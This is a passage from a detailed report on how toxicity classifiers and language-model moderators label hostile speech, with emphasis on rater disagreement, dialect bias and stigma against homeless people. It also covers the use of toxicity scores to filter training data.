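Majority voting then removes raters' disagreements from the final labels. In HateXplain, the dataset of short, often abusive posts in the 2024 audit, raters chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). Of the 782 test posts with the final label "normal", 278 (36%) had been labelled "offensive" or "hate speech" by at least one rater. If the training posts follow the same pattern, a model trained on their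 final labels learns nothing about such objections.

Raters disagreed on 950 test posts. In 545 cases, one rater considered the post normal and another didn't. In the other 405, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. The paper emphasises this second kind of disagreement, but the first matters more to a site deciding whether to leave a post up.

Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than a difference in values. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of toxic comments in context, separates their mistakes from cases where more than one answer is correct.

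### Perspective's definition and its instructions

Perspective's raters worked from a looser definition of toxicity than the public one. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

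A friend's message such as "You jammy bastard, congratulations!" is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave the discussion, so it is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. This mismatch may help explain why the classifier flags friendly swearing.

The looser instructions should also have helped it catch polite stereotypes. A rater could have marked "Most homeless people would rather beg than work" as toxic just because a homeless reader might leave the discussion, but only if the rater thought of that reader. No rater objected to any of the 54 comments in which Kiritchenko and colleagues later found hostility to the poor.

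Raters may also be bad at predicting who will leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, which suggests that insults can keep some people reading even if they drive others away.

Chronis (2026) argues in *NLP as language ideology* that the category of toxicity itself favours people who write in the style of calm, rational debate. On that view, new raters wouldn't solve the problem if they were still asked to rate toxicity. But the choice of raters also matters, since disabled people rated ableist remarks as more toxic than non-disabled people did under the same definition.

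### Raters' beliefs about race

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how Americans' beliefs affect their ratings. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were hostile to Black people but contained no swear words. Five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no prejudice.

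The other study was closer to how developers build a real dataset. The team had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters for each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people.

In both studies, participants rated how offensive and how racist the posts were. They also answered questions about their beliefs, including some from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire. One item is the statement that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

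In the first study, people who scored higher on the racism scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the racism ratings. The second study found a link in the same direction, although it used only one question from the scale.

The raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85, and white raters gave them 3.59. A developer who recruited racially mixed panels without asking about beliefs could still get very different labels from each panel.

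Beliefs had much less influence on ratings of African American English. In the first study, scores on the racism scale correlated only weakly (0.09) with how racist people considered these posts, and not significantly with how offensive they found them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats the findings on anti-Black posts and on dialect without giving effect sizes, which makes the two findings look equally strong.

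Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings from the second study with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people who scored above average on the racism scale (0.29) than with those given by people who scored below average (0.17).

The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers call it a pilot study. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also made the same comparison for ten traits and several kinds of post, so chance could produce some gaps like this. They found no significant gap for offensiveness ratings, which are closer to what Perspective is meant to measure. Even a correlation of 0.29 is weak, so the scores had little in common with either group's ratings.

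### Dialect, mock insults and reclaimed slurs

Raters who don't know a community's way of speaking can mistake ordinary or friendly remarks for abuse. In 2019, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 0.95.

In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets and used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that raters hadn't considered offensive, one classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

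These rates were calculated by taking the raters' labels as correct, so the classifiers were biased even by the raters' own standard. One reason may be how researchers gathered the tweets. They built the first collection by searching for terms on a hate speech list, and raters labelled 77% of its tweets offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

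Sap and colleagues then tested whether the raters had contributed to the bias. They gave separate groups of workers different instructions for rating a sample of 1,351 tweets. The table shows how often workers considered the tweets in African American English offensive.

| What workers knew | Offensive to me | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The likely dialect, as a hint about the writer's race | 23.2% | 33.1% |
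| The writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other changes were. Since every group saw the same tweets, the labels must partly reflect what workers assumed about the writer. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't show which answers were right.

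Drag queens often trade mock insults, which linguists see as a way of coping with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It gave many of the drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. This is good evidence that an account's toxicity score is a poor guide to its hostility, because a white nationalist can write politely. It doesn't show how many of the drag queens' tweets a site would have removed.

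Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without malice. They turned 109 tweets by non-binary people into templates and filled each with different anti-LGBTQ slurs. Six gender-queer people (those whose gender falls outside social norms) judged the resulting posts. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% harmful if the writer didn't.

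The instructions explain part of that gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to writers from outside the group, so the annotators were bound to find outsiders' posts more harmful.

In 464 of the posts, the text made clear that the writer belonged to the group. Only 8% of Perspective's flags on these posts and 4% of Detoxify's were correct. But the published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a fairly good classifier would have had low precision. Perspective wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless posts and Detoxify about half. Detoxify was also at a disadvantage, because Dorn and colleagues had chosen tweets that it scored as highly toxic.

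Reclaimed slurs probably account for a small share of wrong flags, at most 10% for any service in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues. The share could be much higher in a forum where many people use these words about themselves.

### Who has labelled speech about homelessness?

In Chauhan and Foster's British study, people who had experienced homelessness labelled the data. The other studies of hostility towards homeless or poor people relied on coders, subject experts or the researchers themselves. Kim and colleagues, Ranjit and colleagues, and Kiritchenko and colleagues don't appear to have recruited annotators for their experience of homelessness, although some may have had it.

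It is impossible to tell whether any of Perspective's raters had been homeless, because Jigsaw didn't publish their demographics.

Even the British study left out some objections, because it counted a sentence as negative only if both members of a pair said so. The share of sentences that at least one person objected to must have been higher than the published 17%, unless the pairs never disagreed.

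Researchers who consult one group can easily overlook another. One post that Dorn and colleagues used describes a homeless man calling the writer a slur. The team chose its annotators for their gender, so the labels record what gender-queer people thought of the post, and we don't know what homeless people would have thought.

Recruitment methods can also exclude homeless people. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited raters from eight groups, which they chose partly because the crowdwork site Prolific had enough members of each. Homeless people weren't among the eight. Many people in shelters or on the street would struggle to do such work without a computer or reliable internet, so researchers would probably have to recruit them through charities or shelters.

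They would also have to decide whose experience counts. Someone who spent a month on friends' sofas ten years ago may react differently to a joke about looking homeless than someone who slept in a doorway last night.

### Changing who labels and what they see

Recruiting annotators from the targeted group changes the labels, but it doesn't always mean that more texts are labelled toxic. Suvarna and colleagues had three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judge each of 6,822 texts, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders were more likely than members to see harm in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

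For most of these groups, then, members' labels would mainly reduce false positives, but the ratings of ableist remarks suggest the opposite. Nobody can tell which pattern applies to homelessness without asking people who have experienced it.

Existing moderation tools matched the group members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average. About 60% of the posts were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have done almost as well. A Llama model trained on the members' labels beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. Its training posts came from the same source as the test posts, so the gain isn't all due to who did the labelling. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained on outsiders' labels.

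Developers can also keep the disagreement in the label. Suppose three of ten raters object to the stereotype about begging. A majority vote would label it 0, while a "soft" label of 0.3 records the share who objected. A model trained on soft labels learns to predict that share, and a site could send anything the model scores above 0.2 to a moderator.

But a soft label can only preserve objections that raters made, so it would still be 0 for the 54 hostile comments that no rater flagged. Soft labels are therefore most useful when combined with better recruitment of raters.

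Another approach is to predict each rater's answer separately, based on their earlier answers or on facts such as their age and ethnicity. A site could then estimate how a chosen panel, such as people who have lived in shelters, would vote. Predicting from earlier answers requires many answers from each rater. Relying on demographic facts instead means assuming that people with similar backgrounds think alike.

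Researchers can also give raters and classifiers more context. Suvarna and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a comment before and after each post. With these comments, raters judged posts about Muslims, Black people and women toxic more often, and posts about the other five groups less often. The moderation tools did slightly worse with the comments, averaging 59.6% accuracy. The comments were artificial, so real conversations might have a different effect.

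Telling language models about the writer helped only a little in the study by Dorn and colleagues. On posts that clearly came from group members, 5% of GPT-3.5's flags were correct. That share rose to 7% when the researchers told the model in the prompt that the writer belonged to the group, and to 10% when they also included worked examples.

Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models didn't make effective use of clues in the text itself, though their figures suggest that GPT-3.5 used them to some extent. When it wasn't told who the writer was, it wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts with clear clues, compared with about 80% of all harmless posts. Newer models may do better, but a platform often doesn't know who the writer is. If users could post slurs just by saying they belonged to the group the slurs target, trolls would say so too. Guessing from people's profiles would mean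 sorting users by race or sexuality.

### When members of a group disagree

Members of a targeted group often disagree about what is harmful. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected labels from 21 people recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each rater judged 100 texts containing a slur that targets their own community. Overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and 0.21 for the b-word.

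The raters also disagreed about whether a moderation system should report a text as hate speech, even when they imagined the same kind of writer. Alpha for that question was never above 0.25. The panels were tiny and the raters had no training, so these figures can't represent whole communities. But the experts who labelled posts for OATH-Frames often disagreed too, as did disabled people in India and the United States.

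Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective's identity attack score for each text with the share of raters who would report the text. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when raters imagined a Black writer and 0.14 when they imagined a non-Black writer. For the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to raters' answers about a female writer. The exact gaps mean little, because the comparison treats the scores as probabilities, which they aren't. Still, Perspective never scored a text with the n-word below 0.40, so it made little allowance for friendly uses.

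The strongest argument against relying on labels from members of the targeted group is that a platform still needs one rule for what it removes. It can let users filter their own feeds, but it can't delete a post for some people and leave it up for everyone else. If homeless people disagree about a joke, recruiting more of them as raters won't settle whether to remove it.

That is a good reason not to expect a single correct label, but it doesn't justify an ordinary majority vote. If one rater in a hundred has been homeless, a random panel of ten has about a 90% chance of including nobody who has. Even when the panel includes such a person, the other nine can outvote them. A platform could instead review any post that at least a third of raters with experience of homelessness object to. People could dispute that threshold, but they would know what it was.

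## Do large language models moderate this speech better?

Large language models seem to detect more stigmatising speech than toxicity classifiers do, at least when asked about stigma directly, but they also flag many harmless texts. In a study of ten US cities, six models labelled an average of 14% of texts as opposition to local shelters or housing, while human annotators gave that label to 2.5%.

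### A written rule in place of training labels

A toxicity classifier learns what to flag from thousands of labelled comments, whereas a language-model moderator receives a written rule along with the text to judge. A site could write, for example: "Flag any claim that homeless people in general are lazy, dirty or dangerous. Don't flag posts that repeat such a claim in order to reject it." The stereotype about begging breaks that rule, even if nobody has labelled an example of it. The site can also change the rule the same day without retraining the model.

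The site can also give the model context, such as the post a comment replies to, and ask it to explain its verdict. A human moderator can check the explanation against the policy, although it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. But context can mislead a model. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that hints about the writer's ethnicity changed some of four language models' hate speech verdicts.

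A language model often outputs only a yes or no, so site operators who want fewer false alarms have no threshold to raise. They have to rewrite the policy, prompt the model for a rating or combine the outputs of several models.

Some companies offer "guard" models, which are language models trained for moderation. Meta trained Llama Guard on a set list of harm categories, which users can edit. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released a month later, applies whatever policy the developer supplies instead of a fixed list, and explains its verdict. A developer who relies on a built-in hate category should check whether it covers homeless people, since platforms' own rules usually don't.

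*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that both open and proprietary language-model moderators had trouble with implicit gender and racial bias.

### The ten-city study

For *Not in My Backyard*, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and their partners collected 50,087 texts from 2015 to 2025: 34,486 Reddit comments, 9,181 remarks from council meetings, 3,843 posts on X and 2,577 paragraphs from news articles. The 11 search terms included "unhoused", "panhandler" and "affordable housing", so some texts are about housing in general.

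Three trained annotators labelled 1,698 of the texts, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. GPT-4.1 labelled the other 48,389 texts. The 16 categories are the nine OATH frames, six types of comment (such as a rhetorical question or a factual claim) and racism.

Between May and August 2025, the team tested six language models on the 1,698 texts. Each model did the task once with only a short definition of each category and once with five labelled examples added.

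Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples had the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all categories, at 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.43. Macro-F1 gives a category with five positive texts as much weight as one with 1,400, so a few rare categories can lower it.

On the nine OATH frames alone, the large models had no clear advantage over a much smaller specialised one. GPT-4.1 and Gemini each scored 0.42, and so did the Flan-T5 model that Ranjit and colleagues had trained on expert labels in 2024, even though it had learned only from tweets.

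### The prevalence gap

City officials and charities may care more about how common an attitude is than about individual texts. The team therefore calculated each category's "prevalence gap", which is the share of texts that a model assigned to the category minus the share that the annotators assigned to it.

The annotators found opposition to local shelters or housing in 42 of the 1,698 texts, or 2.5%. (Some of the study's tables count 46 of 1,708, which makes little difference.) The models' rate was on average 11.5 percentage points higher, so they gave this label to about 14% of texts, or 237. Even if a model labelling at that rate had found all 42 real cases, 195 of its 237 labels would be wrong.

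The models overestimated the rate of harmful generalisation by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The true rate was 6.9%, so at most about four in ten of their harmful generalisation labels can have been right. They underestimated the rate of factual claims by an average of 30.5 points, against a true rate of 83%, so they missed at least a third of those claims.

| Model | Local opposition | Harmful generalisation | Factual claim | Best macro-F1 |
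|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +9.8 | −1.2 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0 | +9.8 | −7.6 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 | +2.4 | 0.0 | −34.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +27.4 | +27.2 | −23.2 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +14.4 | 0.0 | −61.9 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 | +20.1 | −55.1 | 0.23 |

The last three models, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, account for most of the 11.5-point average. Their average gap for local opposition was 19 points, compared with 4 for the three large models. A charity that uses a small model to keep its data private would therefore get much worse results.

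The large models weren't accurate either. GPT-4.1 overestimated the rate of local opposition by 4 points, giving that label to about 110 texts when it applied to only 42. It did far worse on judgements about who deserves help, overestimating a true rate of 1.4% by 17.8 points. It gave that label to about 325 texts, and at most 23 of those labels can have been right.

The gap for factual claims may be due as much to the label as to the models. The annotators labelled one speaker's statement that homeless people "are not throw away people" as a fact or claim. Five of the six models didn't, which is reasonable because the sentence is a moral judgement.

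### When a gap of zero hides errors

A model can label close to the right number of texts but choose the wrong ones, because false alarms offset misses in the total. Flan-T5 labelled 32 texts as judgements about who deserves help and the annotators labelled 23, a gap of only +0.5 points. But the model's published precision and recall imply that only six texts were on both lists, so it made 26 false alarms and missed 17 real cases.

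The 0.0 for Grok and Phi-4 Mini in the table above also comes from errors that cancel out, because it averages the results with and without examples. Both models gave the harmful generalisation label slightly too rarely without examples, so they must have given it slightly too often with them.

The team suggests reducing false alarms for local opposition by counting the label only if enough of the six models agree on it. The next table shows the effect when the models had no examples. The counts are calculated from the published gaps, F1 scores and vote counts.

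| Models that must agree | Texts labelled | Correct labels | Real cases missed, out of 46 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 144 | 27 | 19 | +5.7 |
| At least 4 | about 47 | about 14 | about 32 | about 0 |
| At least 5 | 14 | 7 | 39 | −1.9 |
| All 6 | 2 | 2 | 44 | −2.6 |

The study reports the −1.9 figure for four models as well as for five. The figure can't be right for four, because 97 of the 144 texts in the first row had exactly three votes, leaving about 47 with four or more.

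Requiring four votes would bring the gap close to zero, but about 70% of the labels would still be wrong and about 70% of the real cases would be missed. A city that only wants a total might accept this, but a moderator who acts on individual texts couldn't. The total is also accurate only while the wrong labels and missed cases cancel out, which may change if people start discussing a new shelter.

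### Housing words and question marks

To find out why the models labelled so many texts as opposition, the team examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly labelled as opposition. They compared these with 672 texts that neither the annotators nor any model had given that label.

| Feature | Shared false alarms | Texts nobody labelled | Real opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about housing or homelessness | 89.7% | 72.2% | 92.9% |
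| Question mark | 32.5% | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| Verbs that express opposition | 8.5% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| "Affordable housing" or similar | 11.1% | 16.8% | 11.9% |

The researchers conclude that the models treated housing words and questions as signs of opposition. In one false alarm, a Reddit user complained that everybody wants more affordable housing but nobody will give up their backyard and two-car garage. Five of the six models labelled the user an opponent of housing, although the user supported it.

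The explanation is plausible, but the 89.7% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because housing words also appeared in 72.2% of the texts that nobody labelled. Question marks distinguish the false alarms from those texts better, since they were more than three times as common in the false alarms. But real opponents ask questions just as often, so a question mark does carry some information.

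The team also edited the false alarms to see which features mattered. Removing the housing words lowered the score in 74% of cases, while removing the question marks had no effect. But the scores came from a simple word-frequency model, not from the six language models. Such a model usually ignores punctuation, which would explain the question-mark result. The researchers could find out which features affect the language models' judgments by giving them the edited texts.

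### False alarms or minority opinions?

Many of the false alarms may be texts on which the annotators disagreed. All three annotators saw local opposition in only four texts, and two of the three saw it in another 38. In a further 135, one annotator saw it and was outvoted. At least one annotator therefore saw local opposition in 177 texts (10.4%). By that count, Gemini (7.3%), GPT-4.1 (6.5%) and Grok (4.9%) all used the label too rarely.

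If one annotator's vote is enough to count a Reddit text as local opposition, the gap changes from +10.9 points to −5.3 (for texts that at least three models labelled). So whether the models found too much opposition or too little depends on how the researchers combined the three annotators' answers. The study doesn't compare the models' labels with those of the outvoted annotators, so we can't tell whether they labelled the same texts.

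The written rule was also narrower than the examples. The prompt defined the category as "Opposition to local homelessness developments", but one example given to the models was a sarcastic remark that a place needs "another beggar", which doesn't mention a development. A model that followed the definition strictly would get that example wrong. The benchmark for mental health stigma by Baes and colleagues had a similar mismatch between its prompts and its annotators' rules.

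Changes to the prompt, including the order of its categories, also affected Qwen's labels. Qwen labelled 12.7% of the texts as local opposition when the team shuffled the categories, and 42.4% when the team kept the order but removed the opening line, which told the model to act as an expert. A city that changed its prompt between two surveys could mistake the effect of the new prompt for a change in public opinion.

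Two charities in South Bend, Indiana, plan to use the system to follow local debates and to campaign against opposition to shelters. They worry that inflated figures could make residents look more hostile than they are. The researchers therefore recommend that people check about 200 texts in each review cycle. If 5% of texts express opposition, a sample of that size contains about ten such texts. Ten is enough for a rough estimate of the total, but too few to measure how many cases the model misses.

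### Seven systems and 125 groups

A platform's choice of model can also determine which groups it protects. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested two dedicated moderation services (from OpenAI and Mistral), four general language models and Perspective API. They generated 958,500 hostile sentences, each combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and an insult such as "are a drain on the system". Most also included a threat or call to action, such as "and they need to be purged".

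On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave these sentences an average score of 0.94, GPT-4o 0.57 and Perspective 0.51. These averages exaggerate the disagreement, because GPT-4o rated how severe the hate was, while Perspective estimated how likely the text was to be toxic. The services also use different thresholds for flagging a text, about 0.63 for Mistral's and 0.40 for OpenAI's.

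Comparing groups is more informative, since every group appeared in the same sentences. Attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those based on race 0.79, but those based on class averaged only 0.58. Scores for class also varied more than those for most of the 12 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.19 for sexual orientation.

The low average for class may not mean that the systems protect poor people less. The list of groups includes "poor people", "beggars" and "hobos", though not "homeless people", and it also includes "rich people", "one-percenters" and "the elite". If all of these count as class, low scores for attacks on the rich could explain the low average.

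The test also barely measures how systems handle calmly stated stereotypes. Only one in 71 of the hostile sentences lacks a threat or call to action, so a system could miss every calmly stated stereotype and still get a high average. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, they are now comparing the systems' results with people's judgements.

Fasching and Lelkes also tested ten prompts, some with a definition of hate speech and some without, on 1,000 sentences. Each language model gave nearly the same answers regardless of the prompt (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another. *xList-Hate* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that language models don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech, and proposes a checklist as an alternative.

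This stability seems inconsistent with Qwen's results in the ten-city study, which changed greatly when the prompt was shuffled. The most likely reason for the stability is that the sentences were so blunt. Almost any definition of hate speech covers a call to purge a group, but whether a complaint about affordable housing counts as opposition depends heavily on the definition. The written definition therefore probably matters most for borderline posts, which are typical of stigma against homeless people.

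### Rare hate in an ordinary feed

The models' false alarms matter more on a real platform, where hateful posts are much rarer than in most test sets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time.

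The team tested GPT-5.1 without examples. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only a very small share of its flags were correct. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern on the mental health benchmark.

The older scoring classifiers also made too many mistakes to remove tweets automatically, but they were useful for ranking them. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. By the averages above, a moderator who read only those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 without ranking. Perspective's identity attack score was the best of these classifiers in most languages.

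GPT-5.1 gave only a yes-or-no answer for each tweet, so the team couldn't use it to rank tweets in the same way. A platform could instead ask a language model for a rating, as Fasching and Lelkes did, but a ten-point scale gives many posts the same score.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using software to choose what people review and letting those people make the decisions. They estimate that Twitter could have cut users' exposure to hateful tweets in English by 80% for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. Their definition of hate speech covers only protected groups, so attacks on homeless people wouldn't count towards that figure.

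### How old are these results?

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Fasching and Lelkes tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in the ten-city study date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025.

Error rates can change quickly from one model version to the next. GPT-4 found fewer than half of the harmful generalisations in OATH-Frames, while its successor GPT-4.1 applied that label far too often in the ten-city study. The two studies used different texts and annotators, so the change in models may not fully explain the difference in results.

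Newer models do better when the correct answer is clear, as in HateCheck. There is less reason to expect such progress on stigma, because annotators often disagree about it. Models still flagged too much in the mental health benchmark in May 2026.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is already replacing many of its human reviewers with AI. In March 2026 it announced "more advanced AI systems" for moderation, according to a Guardian article quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. By June, the company said AI was doing half of its content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, citing Axios.

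The Financial Times reported the same month that Meta wanted to raise this to more than 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes the 90% as a share of the review workload, and only for certain types of content, whereas Hutchinson's headline applies it to staff. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the work is going to large language models.

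In November, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

The improvement is smaller than it may sound. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the AI systems would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly, so the share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%.

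Meta's figures are also averages, and the statement doesn't break them down by rule or language. A system could be much better than people at finding spam and worse at judging a joke about homeless people, and still make fewer mistakes overall.

Meta employees, by contrast, told the Guardian that the AI systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected, and that Meta had cut some review teams by half or two thirds. These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and include no error rates.

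Both accounts could be true. If the AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but make 50% more decisions, total mistakes rise by about 30%. And with fewer people to handle complaints, each mistake is likely to last longer.

Meta's tests presumably count mistakes against its own rules, so an AI system that removed the stereotype about begging would be marked wrong.

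## What happens when toxicity scores are used to filter training data and grade AI models?

AI developers have used Perspective API both to filter language models' training data and to grade the finished models' output. A stereotype that the classifier misses can therefore pass both checks.

Suppose again that "Most homeless people would rather beg than work" scores 0.15 and "I am a gay man" scores 0.55. A developer who removes all training text that scores above 0.2 keeps the stereotype and loses the self-description. If the same classifier then grades the trained model's answers with a threshold of 0.5, it labels the stereotype harmless and "I am a gay man" toxic. A model could therefore get a perfect grade while politely stereotyping homeless people, as long as it never mentions gay people.

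### How researchers came to rely on one classifier

In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers that use or study Perspective by what the researchers did with it.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Graded language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtered data | 29 |
| Criticised the tool itself | 18 |

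The review's fourth category, "pre-training filtering", seems to be broader than its name. The datasets listed under it include a collection of Austrian German comments for training offensive-language detectors.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that nobody validated Perspective for such a central role. Social scientists who build a measure are supposed to define what it should capture and then test whether it does. Jigsaw gave only brief definitions of Perspective's scores, and many researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. In one study the review cites, the scores matched human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. In another, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

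These failures show that researchers needed to check Perspective again for each new use. They aren't evidence that it was bad at its original job, which was finding rude English comments on news sites.

### Filtering the training text

Filtering reduces abusive output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on only the documents that scored at or below a given Perspective threshold. They had each model complete each sentence opening 25 times. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 completions scored above 0.5.

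| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Toxic completion after a harmless beginning | Toxic completion after a toxic beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the output of the detoxified models less toxic, so the improvement was real.

These thresholds are far stricter than the ones websites use. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the test's own cutoff for toxicity, so about 96% of the documents removed at the 0.2 threshold fell below that cutoff. Small biases matter much more at a low threshold. If the word "homeless" raised a harmless text's score from 0.05 to 0.30, a website would still publish the text, but this filter would delete it. But a strict filter would also remove some of the stereotypes that score between 0.2 and 0.5.

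Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity made their models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in those groups' dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One detoxification method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in English typical of white users, and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers had already used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the second set, so the model got worse at predicting text that a toxicity classifier had not flagged.

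Xu and colleagues used labels from Civil Comments to modify a model that was already trained. They didn't filter its original training text, so they didn't test whether filtering with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of text about minorities. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that it does.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) came closer to a direct test in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They ran seven filters on samples of web text and, for people listed in the public database Wikidata, calculated the share of mentions that each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

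| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

At this threshold, Perspective removed almost nothing and treated the four groups nearly equally. The Dolma classifier, trained on Jigsaw's public data, removed mentions of women at two to three times the rate for men. Pornography explains part of the overall gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

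The result is reassuring about Perspective only at a high threshold, and only for people well known enough to be listed in Wikidata, which few people in shelters are.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, looked at identity words as well as names. The same word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. The rates are high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that the word list would remove three quarters of all text about transgender people.

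Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure can't be applied to a whole corpus either, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students often wanted to keep a sentence because it expressed a political view. One such sentence accused Democrats of letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" to win votes. A developer could also keep the stereotype about begging because it expresses a political view.

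Training on hostile text can also help models recognise it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study in which models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxicity. A filter meant to make a chatbot safer could therefore make the same model worse at moderating content.

None of these studies measured what happens to text about homelessness, and Stranisci and colleagues leave socioeconomic status to future work. Research on dialect points to the same kind of loss. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

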